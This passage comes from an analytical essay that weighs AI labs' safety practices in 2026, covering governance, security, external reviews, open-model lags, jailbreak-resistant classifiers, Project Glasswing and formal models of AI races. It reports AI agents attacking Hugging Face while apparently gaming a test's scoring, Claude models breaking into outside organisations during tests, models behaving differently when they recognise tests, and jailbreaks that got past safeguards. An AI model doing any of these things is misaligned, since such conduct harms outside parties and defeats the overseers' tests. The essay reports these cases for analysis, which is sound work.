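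The reply is decent evidence about what Anthropic's present leaders want, but it doesn't fully answer Calvin. A governance check is meant to restrain leaders who want something else, or who have persuaded themselves that pressing on is the careful choice. FLI's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened their pledges to pause, and that some of the companies had made those pledges depend on what competitors do.

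Decisions like those on Amodei's list are also the best outside evidence of commitment to the common good, because a lab can state its values without giving anything up. The clash with the Department of War is a mixed example, since Anthropic accepted a loss to keep its limits but could not see what a customer did within them. FLI records that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It also records that Amodei, when pressed about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

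### Secrets and theft

Research closure is hard to check because a lab that keeps its discoveries to itself will not show outsiders much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets and denying rivals a roadmap.

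The redactions count in Anthropic's favour by Yudkowsky's standard, but they make the rest of its conduct harder to verify, and outsiders can't tell how far each of the two motives explains them. They also don't show whether staff learn only what their own work requires, which is the other half of what Yudkowsky asked for.

More is known about security, mostly because Anthropic has admitted what it will not promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, includes a table of safeguards. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do. Another lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Protection against state-level theft is in the industry column. For the most dangerous capabilities, the policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the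 research organisation RAND. This is close to Yudkowsky's demand that a major government should need more than a routine effort to steal the code. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic's own column lists ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of AI development.

Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, explained the reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People generally understood the old version to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain capabilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have a similar effect.

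He is also candid about existing security. Staff disagreed about whether Anthropic's current standard was meant to stop a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the models, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. He worries that the company neglected routine security because it focused on a few prominent measures.

An employee has little reason to exaggerate his company's weaknesses, so the admission deserves more weight than his view that slowing down would be a mistake. The admission also means that Anthropic had not met the security demand in early 2026, though that doesn't make it worse than its competitors. FLI's panel praised the way Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels, but a framework is a plan, and nobody outside the labs can rank their actual defences.

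### Whether the safety arguments hold up

Yudkowsky wanted a team that writes down its safety assumptions and keeps checking them. Anthropic publishes a lot about this. Its RSP requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight numbered claims to argue that its models will not cause a catastrophe through misalignment, then includes a section on how those claims could be wrong.

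The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes some unflattering disclosures. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and reported an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with weapons. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* highlights another admission, that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and behave differently in them. If so, good test results are weaker evidence for every lab, including those that have not raised the problem.

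METR has reviewed several of these arguments. Its verdicts are the nearest thing to an outside examination of alignment mindset:

- In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that the evidence was generally clear and that some places needed more analysis.
- Anthropic's February report argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers wrote that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.
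- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the August version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

By November METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed part of the reasoning behind it. Such a fault matters more here than in most reports, because a lab that recognises a threshold late may also be late with the safeguards tied to it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the speed-up in progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase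 due to AI itself.

METR's independence has limits. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it relies on the companies for access and computing credits. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was fairly light, and the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions to it. The terms have since improved. Six METR employees now have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff and may publish without prior approval, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

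Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. But FLI found that outside testing at OpenAI finished only after a period of broad internal use, which leaves that period largely unexamined.

Staff departures reveal things that documents don't, but they are weaker evidence because the people who leave are not a random sample. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026, saying that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz treats this as further proof that OpenAI's problems are deeper than Anthropic's. He finds a greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff, but still calls their grasp of the difficulty woefully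 insufficient. He has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals.

### The incidents of 2026

Events over the summer weakened that confidence in operations. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released in August, says the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR published a separate account on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR thinks those agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

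Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, which it discovered by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. In all four cases, the same outside partner had built the test, and a configuration error gave the models internet access they were told they did not have. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos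 5, which Anthropic had not yet assessed.

OpenAI's failure was larger, and its victim went public before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. Anthropic found its cases by looking for them and said publicly that its first search was incomplete, which is how a careful organisation behaves after an accident. The two companies look more alike in how they acted before the accidents. Both ran capable hacking agents behind barriers that failed, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover what had happened in January. Yudkowsky asked for a server room with no outside connection, but neither company reliably knew whether its tests were connected to the outside.

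The incidents FLI's panel held against Google DeepMind and Meta concern ordinary users. For Google DeepMind they include lawsuits alleging that chatbots led people to self-harm and death, and for Meta a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. These incidents are serious, and they are some evidence of how a company weighs harm against growth, but they are poor evidence about containment. A short list of containment failures would not show that a lab is careful either, since a lab that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to disclose.

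### Adequate, safer, or reputed safer

The sixth demand, resources, is the easiest to check. Yudkowsky wanted a two-year lead, and Anthropic doesn't have one, however wealthy it is. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one general measure of capability and trailed it slightly on another.

| Demand | What an outsider can check | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
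|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Who can halt a profitable model | A trust and a scaling officer; the trust did not request a review of the August report | Leadership can override the safety group | No clear body with the power |
| Research closure | What the lab withholds, and why | Withheld most of METR's best evidence on acceleration | Not graded by FLI | Not graded by FLI |
| Operational security | Tests and admissions about theft and containment | No unilateral promise to stop states; four break-ins by its models | Theft defences unknown; the Hugging Face attack | Theft defences unknown; a framework that uses RAND's levels |
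| Common good commitment | Decisions that cost money | Gave up a Pentagon contract; dropped its unilateral pause pledge | Called for global bodies to slow AI when needed; made some safeguards depend on rivals | Dropped earlier pause commitments |
| Alignment mindset | Whether outside experts accept its safety arguments | METR accepted "low" risk but questioned the threshold | Lead writer of its safety reports resigned over culture | D for existential safety; no formal audit |
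| Resources | Size of its lead | Far less than two years | Far less than two years | Far less than two years |

None of the three is adequate. For Anthropic, the security evidence alone settles this, because strength on one of Yudkowsky's demands does not make up for weakness on another, and because the man who led the rewriting of its safety policy admitted the weakness. Readers who think only adequate labs matter need not read further.

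Anthropic is probably safer than most of its rivals. It leads xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral by a wide margin in almost everything FLI measured. The evidence suggests that it also has better governance, fuller disclosure and a more serious safety culture than OpenAI, but not that it has better testing for dangerous capabilities or a better plan for controlling very powerful AI. There is no evidence for comparing the two companies' security against theft. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than Anthropic's reputation suggests.

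OpenAI is safer than the companies at the bottom of the index and has a stronger case on risk assessment than its reputation suggests, though the panel finished its work before the Hugging Face attack. Google DeepMind also ranks well above the bottom group. Its position relative to the other two is the least certain because it has shown outsiders less about who could stop a release and how well its safety arguments hold up under audit.

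These differences affect the choice of comparison world. Anthropic's care matters much more if Anthropic kept out a company like xAI than if the same engineers and investors would otherwise have built a company like OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders used to work.

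## What the lab achieves through its own models and research

A careful lab can lower the total risk even if no rival copies it and no legislature follows its advice. Its models do less harm, some of its safety methods may be cheap enough for others to use, and its best model can help protect other people's systems. Working at the frontier also lets it discover some dangers early.

### Harm that its own models do not cause

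Keeping a careful lab's model from escaping doesn't make any other lab's model more likely to escape. But a criminal whom Anthropic's Claude refuses to help can turn to a less guarded model as soon as one is capable enough.

The less guarded model will often have open weights, so anyone can download its parameters and run it privately. A developer that keeps its model closed can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It gives up these powers for good once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. Users can also often undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

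In recent tests, the safeguards on open models did little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not keep it from attempting attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. That paper was published on behalf of Anthropic,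 which competes with Z.ai, but the government testers had a similar finding about Kimi K3.

Some attackers may prefer an open model even while it is weaker, because they can run it privately, where no company can watch what it does. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal groups could gain a great deal from privately run agents that help at every stage of a break-in.

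The delay that a safeguard provides therefore depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. After GLM-5.3 appeared, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability.

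| Measure | Open model | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Best available, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Index of hacking ability (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

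Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of open models' lag in hacking, but it is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the open models were catching up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a general gap that had widened slightly since October 2025. Both may be right, because the two organisations measured different abilities.

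Epoch's general figure of four months may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. AISI, by contrast, probably overestimates the gap, because its staff did not tune the open models for their best performance. It also warns against applying its results to other abilities. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. According to SaferAI's findings, as reported by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. That fits the general figure, but it is too rough to show how long a refusal to help with such weapons remains effective.

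All of these figures hold only if nobody else offers the same ability sooner. If a rival's closed model is just as capable and has poor safeguards, the careful lab's refusals do not delay access to that ability.

Misuse may become cheaper if it moves to a model that anyone can download. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a report in WIRED, describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated corporate networks. A downloadable DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals, against about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. One attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. The performance gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to pass from one company's network into another's. DeepSeek's model met 21 of the 31 goals in that scenario, and OpenAI's met 27.

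The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new hacking ability would do harm at a steady rate for five years, until defenders had dealt with it. Keeping it from attackers for the first six months prevents 10% of the harm if defenders ignore the warning and still take the full five years. If the warning lets them finish a year early, the delay and the earlier finish together prevent 30%.

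### Safety methods that rivals can adopt

The benefit of a safety method can outlast any such delay, because a rival that adopts the method becomes safer itself. Anthropic's best-documented example is its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that scan user messages and model outputs and block material that would help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a model generate many examples of each, and trains the filters on them.

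Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of jailbreak resistance without something very much like the policy.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that draws detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests. An improved version raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but it needed 23.7% more computing. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, four people got through every level,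 one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that added only about 1% to the computing.

So the filters make misuse much harder without making it impossible, and they have become cheap. The remaining cost lies in the organisation. Karnofsky lists what Anthropic had to do to keep the filters working:

- build them into its production systems and update those systems as the filters changed;
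- deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions;
- get the partners that offer Claude on other platforms to run the same filters.

Many of the people who had to help with this had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting them to cooperate, but he feels "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified the effort. The eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows that a good filter gives no protection where the company fails to apply it. A rival that copies the technique without the organisation behind it may get much less protection than the published tests suggest.

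Other labs use comparable guards. UK AISI and CAISI tested US closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so as to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions run with those safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that even Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. This does not show that the other companies learned from Anthropic, since any developer worried about misuse might think of a filter.

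A careless rival is most likely to adopt a published method that costs little and doesn't make the product slower or more annoying. A filter that takes almost a quarter more computing is too expensive for a company that competes on price, but one that takes 1% more is probably affordable.

Developers of open models have the further problem that a filter works only while they control access to the model. Z.ai's screening does nothing about a downloaded copy. Even if Anthropic gave its classifiers away, they would not protect the models to which misuse is most likely to move. Those models would need protection that stays in the weights after download. AISI says that several strategies could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

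Methods that prevent accidents should spread more easily. A developer can use a better training method before it publishes the weights, and it benefits from a model that follows instructions. But it considers only its own losses from accidents, so a careful lab still has to make the method cheap to use.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use a lead in capability to protect other organisations. Its model Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) with little human guidance. This ability came as the model got better at reasoning about code, though Anthropic did not train it specifically for this.

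On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work and withheld it from everyone else. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes who got access. Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent security researchers did not get access either.

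Mosk studied what followed, using public records of software vulnerabilities. He compared IBM and the launch partners with Chinese technology firms, which never had access to the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They also disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws. They took no longer to fix the flaws that people reported to them, even though the extra discoveries could easily have overwhelmed the staff who check and repair them.

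Mosk also found that the share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. The number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers had not found. According to a summary of the study on Mediafax's page, each firm had earlier disclosed about 29 flaws a month, of which 1.4% is about 0.4 exploited flaws. After the launch, each firm disclosed about 65 a month, of which 0.5% is about 0.3.

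The result still counts in Anthropic's favour, because each disclosure also tells attackers where to look, and Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures led to more attacks. Any larger benefit would come from fixes that prevent later attacks, which Mosk's figures cannot show.

Some of the benefit reached firms that did not have the model. Outside researchers, whom companies pay for each flaw they report, found less to do at the firms with access. A researcher who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This goes beyond the shared fixes that the best-shot rule describes, because the researchers shifted their work to firms without access.

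The estimate is less certain because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. The gain in disclosures shrinks to about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large firms from outside China, according to the same summary. The increase is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the flaws without Mythos, so some would have come to light anyway. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

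That last gap has become more dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A defender that publishes a fix before delivering it can now help an attacker build an exploit cheaply.

### How long the head start lasted

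Rival US labs caught up quickly. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI later counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it, the best in six or seven of ten attempts. By late June, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

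The companies behind these models also restrict dangerous uses, so the date when an attacker could first download a comparable model matters more. Kimi K3, released in July, completed the same simulated attack once in ten attempts. But it never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks that tested writing exploits for the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the strongest models did so in 20 of them on average.

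GLM-5.3 came next. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai said on 14 August it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested its controls and let selected security partners use the model. The weights would then be available to download just under five months after Anthropic's announcement, and less than three months after the June group of organisations joined Glasswing.

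Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as having the ability that Anthropic had been holding back. Barry's less alarming estimate, a lag of six to seven months, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its caution was justified and that a Chinese competitor is reckless, so Barry's figure deserves at least as much weight. Either way, the head start lasted months, in line with the lag figures for open models in general.

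Restricting a model also works only if the model is kept secure. AI Engineering Weekly Digest (2026), a newsletter, reported in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. The report is second-hand and doesn't describe what those users did, but it concerns a security weakness that Anthropic admits elsewhere.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai opposes restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed-model companies should not be left in control. The objection has some merit, because Glasswing's partners were among the largest companies in the world. But Z.ai's remedy gives attackers the tools at the same time as the small teams, and two weeks of early access gives defenders little time to fix anything.

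### Whether safe AI can defend against unsafe AI

Karnofsky's 2023 playbook for reducing AI risk listed a "successful, careful AI lab" among its main proposals. He argued that the lab has to be careful so that its systems are safe to use, and successful so that they are good enough to contribute to alignment research and to strengthening the world's defences. He remained ambivalent about the proposal, because another strong competitor may also push other labs to move faster.

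Glasswing fits the proposal well, because even a well-intentioned lab without a frontier model could not have offered those companies anything better than they already had.

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that such defence fails against the worst danger. He expected the builders of the first safe AGI to limit its capability so that they could understand it, and to tightly restrict its ability to modify itself. They would barely be able to run it without creating something dangerous inside it. A rival that removed these limits could create an unconstrained superintelligence, and he held that no aligned AGI could defend against one. On this view, the only defence is to prevent anyone from building one, which was the purpose of his pivotal act.

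The two men are describing different situations. In Glasswing, the defenders had the stronger tool. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Yudkowsky's defender has the weaker tool because of the precautions that make it safe. Anthropic's main precaution was to limit who could use Mythos Preview, which did not make the model worse at finding flaws. Glasswing's success is therefore not evidence against Yudkowsky's argument.

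Software also favors defenders unusually strongly, because a company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its users. No one can distribute a defense against a new biological virus this way, and Karnofsky allows that biological weapons may be an exception to his optimism.

Even in software, attackers' abilities are growing fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into it in every completed run. Eight months earlier, the best model had succeeded against a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. A lab that fixed every flaw its spring model could find would have to search again with its autumn model.

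Karnofsky's case therefore holds as long as progress is gradual and the careful lab stays near the front, because each round of attackers then faces defenders whose tools are at least as good. It fails if one developer jumps far ahead after removing its precautions, or if precautions start to reduce capability so much that careful labs fall behind. The events of 2026 are consistent with gradual progress, but no one has yet built a system like the one Yudkowsky had in mind, so his claim about superintelligence is still untested. A donor or official who expects a sudden jump should consider the defensive work nearly worthless against loss of control but still useful against ordinary criminals and spies.

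### Evidence and warnings from the frontier

A lab that builds the most capable models can discover what they do before anyone else has to deal with it. A working demonstration can also persuade people who would not be persuaded by an argument. Mosk notes that after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest US banks about it. The Bank of England's governor thought the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

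A similar warning would probably have come soon without Anthropic. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic's decision to hold its model back while others prepared was more distinctive. A careless lab with the same discovery could have sold the model to everyone on the first day, giving others no warning before it was on sale.

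Warnings work best when outsiders can check them. A software company can test a reported flaw for itself within hours, but the risk that a model will help a novice make a biological weapon is much harder to establish. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards because it could no longer show that this risk was low. More than nine months later, after research that included a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects labs to spend a long time in this "grey zone", without enough evidence to reassure the public or alarm it. For such risks, even a careful lab with frontier models and money for experiments may have no clear warning to give.

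A company that runs a popular closed model also gets evidence of how people misuse it. Saxe cites Anthropic's report on what the company called the first cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Nobody can write such a report about a model that criminals run on their own machines, so this source of warnings will shrink as misuse moves to open models.

But outsiders can test those models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, twelve days before Fasano and colleagues published theirs. A careful lab's evidence adds least about models that anyone can download and most about systems that nobody outside the companies has seen, including its own. For those unseen systems, the public depends on what the lab chooses to disclose.

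## What the lab achieves by slowing down alone

A careful lab can hold back by postponing training of its next model until its security is better, or by finishing a model and leaving it unused. The risk it creates falls while it waits, but total risk may fall or rise, depending on whether its rivals slow down too, carry on as before, or use the time to pull ahead.

Anthropic once implied that it would stop if it could not keep its models safe enough. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, defending the withdrawal with an argument about racing that formal models of races only partly support. It still postponed a training run in November.

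### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but a more capable team can take more of them and still win. When μ is large, capability largely determines the winner, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

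A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, because that is how much it prefers its own attempt to a rival's. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the races the team would have won anyway, which are only one in n. The gain and the loss balance when

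s = μ / (e × n),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to protect a victory it probably won't have.

Information about rivals raises the risk further. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a team that leads by 0.1 has a 90% risk of disaster.

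Setting μ to 1 in the paper's formulas gives these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

If one of five teams drops out, the other four each have a better chance of winning, so they take slightly more care. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk falls from 80% to 75%. Halving the enmity among the five teams instead would lower the risk to 60%.

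A lab that stays in the race but refuses every shortcut achieves about the same as one that leaves. A lab that insists on complete safety wins about once in 5,000 races against four rivals that each choose a safety level of 25%. The model leaves out safety research that other teams could use and any tools for defending against a bad AI, so it cannot show what the world loses when a careful lab withdraws.

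### When caution survives among rivals who watch each other

Real developers release one model after another and can see some of what the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many steps, where each player chooses SAFE or UNSAFE at every step. Unsafe work is v times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions. But a player that always chooses UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings, and a player that chooses it half the time runs half that risk. In a simulated population, players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

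In a short race, the prize for finishing first is much larger than anything the players earn along the way. If p is the risk that unsafe work ends in disaster and v is its speed relative to safe work, the players would all do better if everyone played safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/v. But copying successful players leads them to safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At any risk between the two, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would be better off playing safe. Below 33%, unsafe play is the better outcome in the model, which counts only the players' own gains and losses. Including the harm an AI disaster would do to people outside the race would lower that threshold.

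Some of the simulated players, the copiers, start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move. Including these copiers changes neither threshold in a short race. Caution does much better in a long race, where the income from each step matters more than the final prize. At a setback risk of 60%, reckless players dominate the short race, but safe players and copiers outperform them in the long one. A careful lab's example should therefore spread more easily among companies that expect to sell models for many years than among those that expect the next model to decide the race.

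### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that once a race is under way, fear of a disaster does not restrain all the developers, even if the disaster would ruin the winner and the losers alike. The developer in the earlier example pays 1 to deploy, has a 90% chance of a safe system and loses 50 in a disaster. Without a rival, it would wait for a prize above 6.7, since deploying for a prize of 4 would bring an expected loss of 2.4.

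But suppose the developer waits and a rival deploys an equally risky system. The developer then has the same 10% chance of losing 50 and no chance of the prize, an expected loss of 5. If the disaster were ten times worse, the expected losses would be 47.4 for going first and 50 for waiting. Going first is better by 2.6 in both cases, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which developers deploy despite an expected loss. It predicts that smaller accidents wouldn't stop a race to AGI either, because the prize would remain.

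This reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever the developer does. The paper describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would exceed the first mover's gain. The paper's answer is that the players in that model have not yet started racing. But it matters more whether the rival's decision still depends on what the developer does, which can be the case late in a race as well as before it.

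The cancellation also requires the two systems to be equally dangerous. If the careful lab's system has a 98% chance of being safe and the rival's has 90%, the careful lab expects a gain of 1.9 from going first and a loss of 5 from letting the rival go first. In this case, making the disaster worse gives the careful lab a stronger reason to hurry. This is a serious argument against slowing down alone, but a lab that wrongly believes itself the safest can use it too.

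### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people recruited online play a similar game in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won a prize. A winner who had always played Unsafe then faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had played it half the time faced half that chance.

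The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People with a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as people with a maximum of 60%. A separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict who played Unsafe. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

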